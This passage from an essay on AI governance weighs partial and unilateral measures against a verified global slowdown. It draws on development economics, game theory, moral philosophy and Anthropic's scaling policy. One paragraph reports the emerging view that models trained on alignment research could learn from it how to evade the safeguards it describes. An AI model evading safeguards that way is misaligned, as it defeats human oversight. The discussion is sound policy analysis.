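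This is plausible for verification. If two governments can see where the chips are and do nothing else, they have given away some secrets, but if they later decide to slow down, they can do so much faster than if they had to start from nothing. Transparency is more doubtful. If companies published their training methods without the full plan's limit on capability, they would help the developers behind them catch up, making the race closer. So the core that Greenblatt describes is itself like the two pills, because transparency may do harm without a verified limit.

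Friedman would begin with much less and treat AI 2040's Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. The United States and China could notify each other of important developments, test models together for specific catastrophic capabilities, set up crisis hotlines, agree to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and let each other's inspectors visit declared civilian data centres under agreed conditions. Obligations would be narrow and concessions reversible. Third parties would settle disputes, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give notice.

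Most of these measures work almost independently of one another, an advantage that Friedman doesn't mention. A hotline is useful even if the inspections never happen, and neither country falls behind by installing one. The measures are more like the ankle rub and the eye drops, so a government can adopt whichever it can get. One exception is Friedman's suggestion that the United States ease its export controls in return for Chinese concessions. It could stop selling chips if China broke its word, but it couldn't get back those it had already sold.

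The weakness of this approach is that it may be too slow. Friedman doesn't say how long the steps would take, and if superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030, as the plan predicts, the small agreements might have got only as far as the hotline by then. Someone who expects it much later has little reason to rush through the small steps. Greenblatt and Friedman therefore disagree more about how much time there is than about institutions. They also mean different things by doing less than the full plan. Greenblatt defends an incomplete version of a large arrangement, while Friedman wants a small arrangement that works.

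Friedman also argues that state capacity is specific to particular tasks, so a frightened government can't draw on a general reserve of it. This argument applies even if there is plenty of time. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but badly suited to independent audits. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise but can't direct its companies as quickly. AI 2040's Plan A requires each country to acquire the other's strengths within about three years. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, many of the verification systems don't exist yet, and core work on some of them is late or hasn't begun.

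### Laws without practice

Poor countries have often copied the institutions of rich ones in order to gain their strengths. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) argue that much of this copying has reproduced the appearance of a working state without its abilities. They call this isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations. An agency adopts the laws, job titles and procedures of a successful agency abroad, and gains money and respect for doing so whether or not it does its job.

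Mozambique reformed its public finances after its civil war, with new budget laws and a modern computer system for moving money. When donors assessed the results, its system scored higher than any other in Africa except those of South Africa and Mauritius. But in the assessments that Andrews and others studied, Mozambique averaged a B for what its laws and procedures required and a C for what officials actually did. Budget documents were excellent, but it was hard to find out how ministries spent the money. Officials said the new system demanded management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

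The gap between B and C is not enormous, and a country with good laws and mediocre practice may well be better off than one with neither. Other cases are worse. In 1996 researchers found that 48 percent of teachers were absent from rural government schools in several Indian states. The government later spent heavily on buildings, hiring and training. When the researchers returned in 2008, they found higher enrollment and better schoolhouses, but preliminary figures again showed 48 percent of teachers absent. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission built a modern courthouse that judges used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

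Pritchett and colleagues also estimate how long it would take weak states to become as capable as Singapore. They take a 2008 index of government effectiveness, scaled so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, and assume that each country started at 1 at independence and has improved at a steady rate since. Myanmar scored 2.5, a gain of 1.5 points in 60 years. At that rate it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. They repeat this with two other indexes and average the results. The 15 weakest states would need 672 years on average, and the next 15 would need 209.

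These figures are not forecasts, and they are sensitive to the choice of index. Haiti would need 583 years by one index and 4,080 by another. They also assume that states improve steadily, which some do not. By the same arithmetic, Singapore covered the whole distance in the 43 years after independence. But the figures make it hard to believe that donors had been speeding up improvement much.

One reason, according to Pritchett and colleagues, is premature load bearing, in which reformers ask too much of new organisations too soon. An agency that might have learned to do a simple job gets a complicated one, fails at it, and loses the support it needed to improve. This supports Friedman's preference for starting small, and counts against the hope that a poor version of a large plan will gradually turn into a good one. A poor version might still improve if the people running it can see where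 it fails and have a reason to fix it, but an agency whose reputation depends on having the right forms has little reason to look for its failures.

The governments that matter most for AI are not weak states, so the centuries in these estimates don't apply to them. Regulating AI also differs from running schools, where teachers give millions of lessons a day with nobody watching. A country may have only a handful of frontier developers and a limited number of large data centres to oversee. Pritchett and colleagues also accept that copying works well where a problem has the same technical solution everywhere, as with vaccines. Counting chips may be such a problem, but deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release is not, because it takes judgement and no regulator would have experience with superintelligence.

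Mimicry is more dangerous for AI than for schools in one respect, because an agreement between rivals works only if each can rely on what the other is doing. Suppose the careless company in the table promises to slow down but doesn't, and an inspectorate that has offices but no engineers confirms that it has. The careful company then slows down, believing the risk is 6.5 percent when it is actually 18.3 percent, and neither it nor its government has any reason to reconsider. If the treaty had no inspectors, they would have remained suspicious. Governments could test whether inspectors are capable of detecting violations, for instance by secretly carrying out a forbidden training run and seeing whether anyone notices.

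### Good advice and its political effects

Acemoglu and Robinson (2013) argue in *Economics versus Politics* that even a reform that works as intended can do harm later by changing who has power. Economists usually advise governments to remove market failures, such as a trade union's power to push wages above the market rate. But unions have also helped create democracy in many countries and have acted as a counterweight to employers and political elites. Workers join unions partly for the higher wages. If a government takes away that benefit, unions shrink, and the groups that were already strongest may then get policies that cost the economy far more than the unions did.

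In their model, a government chooses a policy x today. The policy affects the distribution of power tomorrow, π(x), and that distribution determines tomorrow's policy through a function ξ. An adviser who considers only today's welfare, W₁, looks for the policy at which no small change would help, so that W₁′ = 0. If the adviser also cares about tomorrow's welfare, W₂, the condition is

W₁′ + W₂′ × ξ′ × π′ = 0

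The second term is the product of the effect of today's policy on power, the effect of power on later policy, and the effect of later policy on welfare. An adviser can ignore it only if one of these effects is zero. This resembles the theory of second best, but Acemoglu and Robinson think they can say more about which policies are dangerous. They worry about policies that strengthen groups that are already dominant or weaken the groups that hold them in check.

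One of their cases compares gold in Australia with diamonds in Sierra Leone. When many small miners dig in the same place, each leaves less for the others, so the standard economic advice is to give the whole deposit to one large producer. After prospectors found gold in Australia in 1851, the local elite wanted to ban mining or lease the land to large enterprises. But the gold was on Crown land, and the British authorities, wary of that elite, let anyone dig who paid 30 shillings a month. Soon half the men in Victoria were in the goldfields. The miners resented the fee and began to organise, which helped to make Australian politics more democratic. In Sierra Leone, large and very profitable mining interests helped to make politics less democratic.

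The two countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much was due to the mines, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe their cases as mainly illustrative. But the same question arises for AI. A well-coordinated world might replace competing AI companies with a single careful project, which would end the race and the duplicated effort. If a real government merged its companies, it would also remove the rivals, critics and alternative employers that limit what any one company can do. The people running the merged project could then have a lot of influence over the rules for the next stage. Similarly, a licensing law that only the largest developers can afford to comply with may make AI safer at first but also put those developers in a better position to write later laws.

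Anyone who proposes part of an ideal arrangement should therefore ask who will be stronger once it is in place, and whether the ideal version relied on a check that the partial version lacks. This is not a general argument against regulation, because a race that a single company wins could concentrate power even more.

### Compared with what?

Whether a partial arrangement is better than none also depends on what would happen without one. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that economists should compare "alternative real institutional arrangements". He criticised what he called the nirvana approach, which compares an existing institution with an ideal and calls the existing one inefficient because it falls short. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes him as saying that this approach is especially prone to three fallacies: "the grass is always greener", "the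 free lunch" and "the people could be different".

People who argue for a slowdown can make three mistakes. They may assume that because companies handle AI badly, a government agency would handle it well. They may forget that a slowdown also delays useful AI. And they may assume that inspectors will never take bribes and presidents will never use the monitoring system against their opponents. A weak treaty has all the problems they overlook. The full treaty has none of them on paper, but that is no reason to reject the weak one, because the real alternative might be a race, or a domestic law with problems of its own.

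Opponents of a slowdown can make the same mistake. The writer Ramez Naam objects that the controls in AI 2040's Plan A would violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and against searches, and he calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism. thezvi replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a world where AI develops at full speed without major restrictions and nothing goes seriously wrong. Naam doesn't accept that such a world is unrealistic, because he has seen no believable model of how AI could improve itself so quickly. Their dispute is therefore largely the disagreement about the future that Buterin noticed.

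Demsetz allowed that an ideal could serve as a standard for measuring several real alternatives, as Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) explains. The theory of second best adds that the alternatives should be measured by their results, such as the total risk, because an arrangement can share many features with the ideal and still do worse. Even people who recommend comparing real alternatives can find it hard to do. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) accuses Demsetz himself of taking the nirvana approach in a famous paper on property rights, published two years before he condemned that approach.

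## Should an actor do its part in a plan that others will not follow?

To compare real alternatives, we have to predict what other people will do, and sometimes what we will do ourselves. Philosophers disagree about whether such predictions affect what someone ought to do.

### Professor Procrastinate

In a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome. If he declines, somebody else will write a slightly worse review. The question is whether he should accept.

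*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith and describes two main answers. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he could perform over his life. Actualists think he should decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted.

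Possibilism has the awkward result that the professor should accept the invitation to review, even though his accepting will turn out worst for everyone. Actualism seems too lenient, since it excuses him from a duty only because he would neglect it. Jackson and Pargetter replied that he still ought to accept and write the review, because that is the best he can do, even though he ought not to accept. This sounds odd, because we normally think that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

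Most of this debate assumes there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people who think the future is open, in which case there may be only a chance that he would finish. Suppose his review would be worth 10, somebody else's 6, and a missing review nothing. If he would finish with probability p, accepting is worth 10p, so on a simple calculation he should accept if p is above 60 percent.

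A company that plans to build frontier AI, and to stop if it becomes too dangerous, may be in the professor's position. Perhaps the best outcome is that it takes part and stops when it needs to, the second best is that it stays out, and the worst is that it takes part and never stops. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A possibilist needs to know only that the company could stop, but an actualist needs to know whether it would, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. This makes it harder to count on the company to stop, though it doesn't show that it would carry on.

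### Slice and Patch

Possibilists consider only what the agent could do. The professor could write his review, so they would tell him to act as if he will finish it. They would not tell a company to act as if its rivals will stop, because it cannot make their decisions for them.

In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, a patient needs an operation that takes two doctors, Slice and Patch. Each plays golf instead, knowing that the other won't turn up. Slice would do no good by going alone, and might do harm by cutting open a patient whom nobody will stitch up. Podgorski, in *Wouldn’t it be Nice?*, doubts that Slice acts wrongly by staying away. Yet something has clearly gone wrong if the patient dies when the two doctors could have operated together.

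One possible explanation is that Slice should at least have phoned Patch. Likewise, an AI company that would do harm by stopping alone might have no duty to stop but could still have a duty to find out whether its rivals would stop too.

### Rules that only work if everyone follows them

Some moral theories seem to tell people to do their part whatever others do. According to the simplest form of rule consequentialism, an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Derek Parfit raised what he called the ideal world objection, that a rule can have wonderful results when everyone follows it but disastrous ones when some people don't. If everyone were a pacifist, for example, there would be no violence, but in our world a pacifist can't protect anyone from a murderer.

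Adding exceptions to the rule doesn't help. "Never use violence, unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can" would work as well as pacifism if everyone followed it, because the second half would never apply. A rule for AI could go wrong in the same way. "Never train a model above the limit, unless someone else does, and then race as recklessly as you can" is as good as a sensible treaty as long as everyone stays under the limit.

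Defenders of rule consequentialism have responded by dropping the assumption that everyone accepts the rules. Brad Hooker suggests judging rules by what would happen if 90 percent of people accepted them. Michael Ridge would average the results over all levels of acceptance, and Derek Parfit preferred rules that do best at every level.

Podgorski argues that these changes miss the real problem, and illustrates this with imaginary "utility landmines". A "goodmine" produces endless happiness when triggered, and a "badmine" destroys the universe. Suppose the rule is "do a jumping jack at noon every day". A goodmine goes off only if everyone follows the rule, and a badmine goes off if anyone does a noon jumping jack while others ignore the rule. Most people do ignore it, so one jumping jack would destroy the universe. The simple theory still permits the jumping jack, because the results would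 be wonderful if everyone followed the rule. Hooker's theory has the same problem if the goodmine instead goes off when 90 percent of people follow the rule.

Podgorski thinks these theories go wrong by judging an act by worlds that differ from ours in ways that aren't up to the person acting. This "distant world objection" applies even when the imagined worlds aren't ideal, so it extends well beyond rule consequentialism. It threatens theories about which character traits it would be best for everyone to have, and some readings of Kant's test of whether we could will that everyone act as we do. It also applies to the inference "a well-coordinated world would pause, so this company should pause", because the company can't bring about a well-coordinated world by pausing.

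The best reply is probably to treat distant worlds as one source of reasons among several. Someone may pay a train fare they could easily dodge because the railway would close if nobody paid, even though they know one fare makes no difference. Such reasons can be outweighed when following them would be disastrous, so nobody has to set off a badmine. Podgorski answers that such a reason must sometimes decide a close case, so a mine that nothing we do could trigger would affect what we ought to do, which seems absurd. A defender can reply that this assumes what is in dispute, since the person who pays the fare already thinks a world they can't bring about is relevant.

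Even if the reply succeeds, it adds little support to the argument that a company should pause alone. If pausing alone would make a catastrophe much more likely, that risk outweighs the reason to pause drawn from the ideal world. That reason could decide the question only where pausing makes little difference to the risk.

### A game of restraint

Neither objection shows that a company should race, since its rivals may be more willing to hold back than it thinks. Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each result to the developer making the choice.

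| Its choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If the other developer restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Restraint is therefore better only when p is above two thirds. A developer with no idea what the other will do might put p at one half. Restraint would then be worth 5 and racing 6, so the developer would race.

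The developers are in the same position as Craigslist users, not in a prisoner's dilemma. If both race, neither can gain by stopping alone, and both get 4 when they could have had 10. As Podgorski notes, Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan had made the general point that everyone can do what is best given what the others do and still end up with a worse result than they could have reached together.

A pessimistic forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 7 and racing 6.8, so both restrain. If a respected forecaster announces that the chance is only 60 percent and both developers believe it, restraint is worth 6 and racing 6.4, so both race. Without the forecast, both would certainly have restrained. The forecaster can then cite the race as proof that people had been too optimistic,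 and both developers will trust each other less next time.

A chief executive may race while believing that almost everyone in the industry would rather slow down. Suppose two developers are each 90 percent sure that the other wants to show restraint, but think that a rival who wants to has only a 70 percent chance of going through with it, because the rival has doubts too. Each then puts the chance of the other's restraint at 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, which is just too low to justify its own restraint.

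Pessimists are sometimes right. In a prisoner's dilemma, both developers would race however much they trusted each other. Even in this game, a developer that holds back because it is optimistic gets nothing if the other doesn't share its optimism.

A forecaster can reduce the damage by separating two chances that people often confuse: that China will join a pause, and that it would join if the United States offered terms that both could check. The first may be very low mainly because nobody expects an offer. On 6 December 2026, Amodei called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). The remarks are consistent, because the United States would give up far less by making an offer than by pausing alone.

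### "Others will, so we should"

People in AI companies sometimes argue that a better world would not build powerful AI yet, but that they should build it because others will. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) makes a similar argument. It concedes that a wiser civilization would probably approach AI "quite differently", but says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

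The remark about a better world is an admission and doesn't support building. The claim that others will build isn't enough to justify it either. Even if a robbery will happen whether or not you drive the getaway car, that doesn't make it right to drive. Podgorski accepts that we can have a reason not to join in something wrong that people are actually doing, even if our refusal wouldn't prevent it. A researcher who refuses to work for a frontier developer can appeal to this kind of reason without imagining a better world.

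The argument therefore also depends on the claim that things will go better if this particular company takes part. Amodei defends it with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about those methods. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

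He also concedes that leading the field speeds it up. So powerful AI may be coming anyway, but when it comes depends partly on Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals hurry to keep up, they are partly responding to Anthropic, so it can't treat all of their speed as beyond its influence.

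Critics reply that every competitor can use the same excuse. If five companies each race because the other four will, each helps make the excuse true for the rest. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a Chinese developer could say something very similar about the United States. In November 2026 *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, made the related charge that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

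In the game, once both developers are racing, each would do worse by stopping alone, so this reply doesn't prove that any one company is wrong to race. But it shows that "others will" can't justify the race as a whole, because each company is one of the "others" that its rivals cite.

Any company can excuse itself by claiming to be more careful than the rest, but they can't all be right, and each has a great deal of money at stake. Outsiders should therefore give the claim little weight by itself, and look for things the company does that a careless rival making the same claim would not do.

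### What one company will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version, which took effect in July 2026, says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

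For AI that can do the work of its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans ambitious security research and regular risk reports with outside review. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding. Every developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither an insider nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal them to cause one.

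Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to commit the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, regardless of what other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that some of today's industry-wide recommendations were once commitments Anthropic made alone. The company says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. As the earlier example of two developers showed, slowing down alone carries this danger only if the company would lose much of its lead to a more careless developer.

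The policy puts some limits on using competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, must approve the report. This forces Anthropic to state its excuse openly, but everyone who has to approve it is part of the company's own governance, and careless competitors could adopt the same procedure.

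### "We stop if they stop"

A developer that won't stop alone can promise to stop if others do. Anthropic's policy contains two commitments of roughly this kind, both about models capable enough to automate AI research. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures and delay development until it can make that argument too.

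Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That may well be the most likely case, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is a much weaker promise.

Promises like the second one can also be circular. If every developer promised to be careful once all the others were, they could all stay careless without breaking their promises, because nobody would have to go first. Diplomats avoid this by writing treaties that come into force on a set date after enough states have ratified them. Developers could similarly sign a pledge that binds nobody until all the named companies have signed, and then binds them all on the same day.

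Each developer also has to be able to check whether the other has kept its promise. Amodei's condition is a "truly global, verifiable pause", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Suppose that, in the game, inspectors would quickly notice if one developer raced, so the other could stop restraining itself before it lost much or the racer gained much. Restraining alone might then be worth 3 instead of 0, and racing against a restrained rival 5 instead of 8. Restraint is now worth 3 + 7p and racing 4 + p, so restraint is better if p is above one sixth. The developers need much less trust because they lose less if they wrongly trust each other.

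"We stop if you stop" usually implies "and we carry on if you don't". In the game above, the other developer only needs to believe the first half, since it would rather stop than race against a rival that stops. In a prisoner's dilemma it needs to believe both halves, because it will race if it thinks you will stop whatever it does.

A developer that promises to stop later has Professor Procrastinate's problem, because its rivals have to predict whether it will keep its word. Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Trust, and the company has to publish the change but faces no set penalty for making it. A law or a contract with heavy penalties would make a promise more credible. So would an outside body with the power to decide when the condition for stopping has been met.

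Past sacrifices are evidence too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and asked lawmakers to require everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Six weeks is a real concession if rivals are only a few months behind. But Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16 percent that day, so investors do not seem to have seen the announcement as much of a sacrifice. The 14-day wait is useful mainly for testing whether other companies will follow, since Anthropic loses little if they don't.

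## Does choosing well now require a picture of the ideal?

Anthropic could decide to delay a training run by six weeks without first settling how a wiser civilization would govern AI. Some philosophers think such decisions still depend on a picture of the ideal, while others think the picture is unnecessary or even harmful. Their arguments are mostly about justice, but they apply to AI with little change.

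### Rawls, Sen and the mountains

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) dominated later political philosophy, began with "ideal theory", the study of which principles would govern a perfectly just society if everyone complied with them and conditions were favourable. Oxford University Press (2021) notes that Rawls said very little about how to overcome actual injustices. But he thought ideal theory was "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". He saw the ideal as both a standard for judging existing institutions and a long-term goal for reforming them.

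The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in 2006 that we don't need a picture of the ideal as a standard for comparing options. As openDemocracy summarises his argument, we can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is higher than both. Knowing the ideal also isn't enough to rank the other options. Someone who thinks the Mona Lisa is the perfect picture may still have no idea whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh.

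Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country if everyone had insurance and nothing else had changed. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into just and unjust classes both as unjust, even though they obviously differ.

Sen seems to be right that we can rank options without a picture of the ideal, and a lot of AI policy consists of such ranking. A government that can afford either a crisis hotline or more people to test models, but not both, can ask which would reduce the danger more. A theory of the perfect global authority would not help it much.

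But *A Theory of Justice* also used the ideal as a goal, and Sen's argument is weaker against that use. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) points out that we may have to decide whether one generation should make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society, which is hard to do without some idea of what that society would be like. In 2010 the philosopher A. John Simmons made a similar argument using Sen's mountain analogy. A climber who always walks uphill may end up on a foothill, with a valley between them and the highest peak. The climber can use Sen's method to judge which of two places is higher, but not to work out which way to walk to reach the highest peak.

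### Sure gains and distant ones

Gerald Gaus accepted this point in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) and then used it to cast doubt on ideals. The mountains in Gaus's version come from a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which a system has N parts and the contribution of each part depends on K others. If K is zero, the parts don't affect one another. We can then improve each part separately, and every uphill path leads to the top. If K is N − 1, each part depends on all the others, so changing one can change the value of everything, and the value of one arrangement tells us nothing about its neighbours. In between there are usually several peaks, and a climber can get stuck on a low one. (Parts that depend on one another are also what causes the problem of second best.)

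In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that can let markets, bureaucrats or voters decide each of four matters: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. That gives 3⁴, or 81, possible societies, and ten such matters would give 59,049. At present, bureaucrats decide about public goods and markets decide the rest. A certain kind of socialist gives this arrangement a score of 50 for justice and gives 100 to the ideal, in which voters decide everything except private goods. Letting voters decide about public goods would make the society more like this ideal, but its score might fall to 40 because the rich would dominate the voting. Letting bureaucrats decide incomes would make it less like the ideal, but its score might rise to 60.

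Gaus calls this "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him describing one option as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice". The other is an ideal we know much less about. Gaus asks how we can be so sure that the ideal deserves a score of 100 if we can hardly predict how a society two steps away would work.

The same numbers work for AI. The scores below are invented, and people who fear governments more than companies would choose others.

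| Arrangement | Steps from a verified slowdown | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One secret American project replaces the competing companies | 4 | 60 |
| Today | 3 | 50 |
| American and Chinese developers publish their methods | 2 | 40 |
| Inspectors also count both countries' chips | 1 | 65 |
| Verified slowdown | 0 | 100 |

The secret government project is better than today's situation because it ends the race between American companies. But it leaves the world further from a verified slowdown, because the government has more to hide from foreign inspectors. Publishing methods brings a slowdown closer but at first makes things worse, because it helps trailing developers catch up.

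Suppose that an attempt to reach the slowdown succeeds with probability p, and otherwise leaves the world stuck at 40. The attempt is then worth 100p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 60p, while the secret project is worth a certain 60. The attempt is better if p is above one third. If we have overrated the slowdown and it is really worth some lower value v, p has to be above

20 / (v − 40)

For a slowdown worth 70, the required chance of success is two thirds. For one worth 60 or less, no chance of success is high enough. Simmons is right when the chance of success, p, and the value of the slowdown, v, are both high, but Gaus objects that we don't know either very well.

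The consequences of failure matter too. A society that fails to become perfectly just can usually try again, but one that loses control of AI may not be able to. If a failed attempt ended in catastrophe and scored 0 instead of 40, p would have to be above 60 percent.

The choice also depends on whether we can take the sure gain now and set out for the distant peak later. Suppose p is one half, and that in a few years engineers will know whether the inspections work. Starting the slowdown at once is worth 70. If the United States can set up the secret project and still abandon it for a slowdown later, it gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. So it should set up the project and wait for the engineers' answer. Starting the slowdown at once would be better if nobody could ever dismantle the project, since setting it up would then be worth only 60, or if superintelligence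 were going to arrive before the engineers had their answer.

So we can decide without a detailed picture of the slowdown, as long as we have a rough idea of how good it would be, how likely we are to reach it, and whether the step we take now would prevent it. Many steps raise no conflict between present safety and a later slowdown. A hotline between Washington and Beijing, for example, makes the world a little safer and probably also makes a slowdown easier to reach.

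Wiens (2017) warns that a metaphor can blind us to whatever it leaves out. The mountain metaphor leaves out how we judge that one point is higher than another, and most of the dispute about AI is over that judgment. Those who expect superintelligence soon rate AI 2040's Plan A very highly, while those who think AI is a normal technology rate it very poorly. Better knowledge of how to reach it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

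### Five thousand imaginary landscapes

*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) tries to estimate how often walking uphill leaves people stranded, using a computer simulation instead of guesswork. The simulation generated 5,000 landscapes, each a 33-by-33 grid of possible societies with 1 to 19 randomly placed peaks, and released hundreds of imaginary travellers into each landscape.

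At every step, a "problem-solving" traveller looked at the eight neighbouring squares and moved to the best one, stopping when none was better than the one it was on. An "ideal-oriented" traveller picked out the three neighbouring squares closest to the highest peak and moved to the best of those, even if that meant going down.

All the ideal-oriented travellers reached the highest peak, but only 35 percent of the problem-solvers did. The problem-solvers still climbed to 73 percent of its height on average, counting those who reached the top, and they never had to go down. The ideal-oriented travellers went down in about 17 percent of their steps and spent 12 percent of their journeys lower than where they had started.

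Hankins and colleagues then removed between 3 and 39 percent of the squares, to represent societies that nobody could bring about. Overall, 67 percent of the ideal-oriented travellers now reached the top, compared with 31 percent of the problem-solvers. The ideal-oriented travellers still did better on average, but those who failed ended lower, at about 37 percent of the top's height, compared with 56 percent for problem-solvers who failed. With about a third of the squares missing, only 39 percent of ideal-oriented travellers reached the top.

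These figures depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. The ideal-oriented travellers always knew where the highest peak was, and it never moved, so the simulation doesn't test Gaus's doubt that we have such knowledge. But these travellers also couldn't take long detours, as a sensible reformer would if the direct route were blocked.

The simulation's travellers can cross a valley unharmed, so it also leaves out the danger of an irreversible disaster while AI policy is at a low point. If the chance of such a disaster were 10 percent a year (an invented figure), three years at the low point would carry a 27 percent chance. Anyone who recommends a step that makes things worse for a while should therefore say how long the bad period would last, though not taking the step may be just as dangerous.

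### Ideal governance for AI

In a 2018 research agenda, the political scientist Allan Dafoe identified "ideal governance" as a part of AI governance. Researchers in this field might ask what a laboratory committed to safety would put in its constitution, while more conventional researchers might study how present laws and incentives affect private AI laboratories. Rory Gillis has since defended the field against charges that it is dangerous, demotivating and useless for action.

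The first charge goes back to Cold War liberals, who feared that believers in a perfect society would force everyone into one way of life, or excuse present suffering for the sake of the future. Gillis replies that an ideal can leave people free to live as they like, and that we can replace it when we think of a better one. But Karl Popper had already seen that if we change the ideal along the way, the steps we have taken may turn out to lead away from the new one. A flexible ideal is less dangerous, but it gives us less reason to accept losses for its sake.

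Describing an ideal might discourage people, because a good world may seem far away or the ideal may look strange. Gillis thinks that hopeful visions move some people more than warnings of extinction do, and mentions Al Gore's speech about what the internet would make possible. The speech shows that a vision can inspire people, but not that visions of AI governance usually do. Gillis has no real answer to the worry about strangeness. A commenter adds that almost any plausible account of life after advanced AI will look strange, much as our own society would have baffled a medieval scholar.

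Gillis uses an example about work to discuss whether a picture of the future is useful. We might want AI to take over the dull jobs and leave people the fulfilling ones, or we might want it to do all the work so that everyone has leisure. A government with the first aim would encourage AI that works alongside people, while one with the second might prepare a universal basic income. The picture of the future does affect what to do now in this case, but it can be very rough, and an undecided government could do some of both.

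### Small, correct decisions

Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, distrusts master plans for AI. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney (2026) expects success to come from institutions that keep making better decisions as the facts change. One reason is that experts change their minds quickly. Watney writes that two or three years earlier, people in AI safety agreed that developers should include alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people want. The emerging view is the opposite, because models can learn from the same research how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring the earlier practice would now look like a mistake.

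The title comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked whether humanity could survive technologies such as nuclear weapons. He rejected the obvious grand solutions. He thought a ban on the technologies would fail because their useful and harmful sides were too closely connected, and he noted that the resolve to abolish war after 1918 had lasted only twenty years. In the decades after the essay, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, the test ban treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

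This history gives only moderate support to Watney's view. It took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and by Watney's account, on at least two occasions avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. A method that needed that much luck might not work again, and Watney expects us to have far less time with AI.

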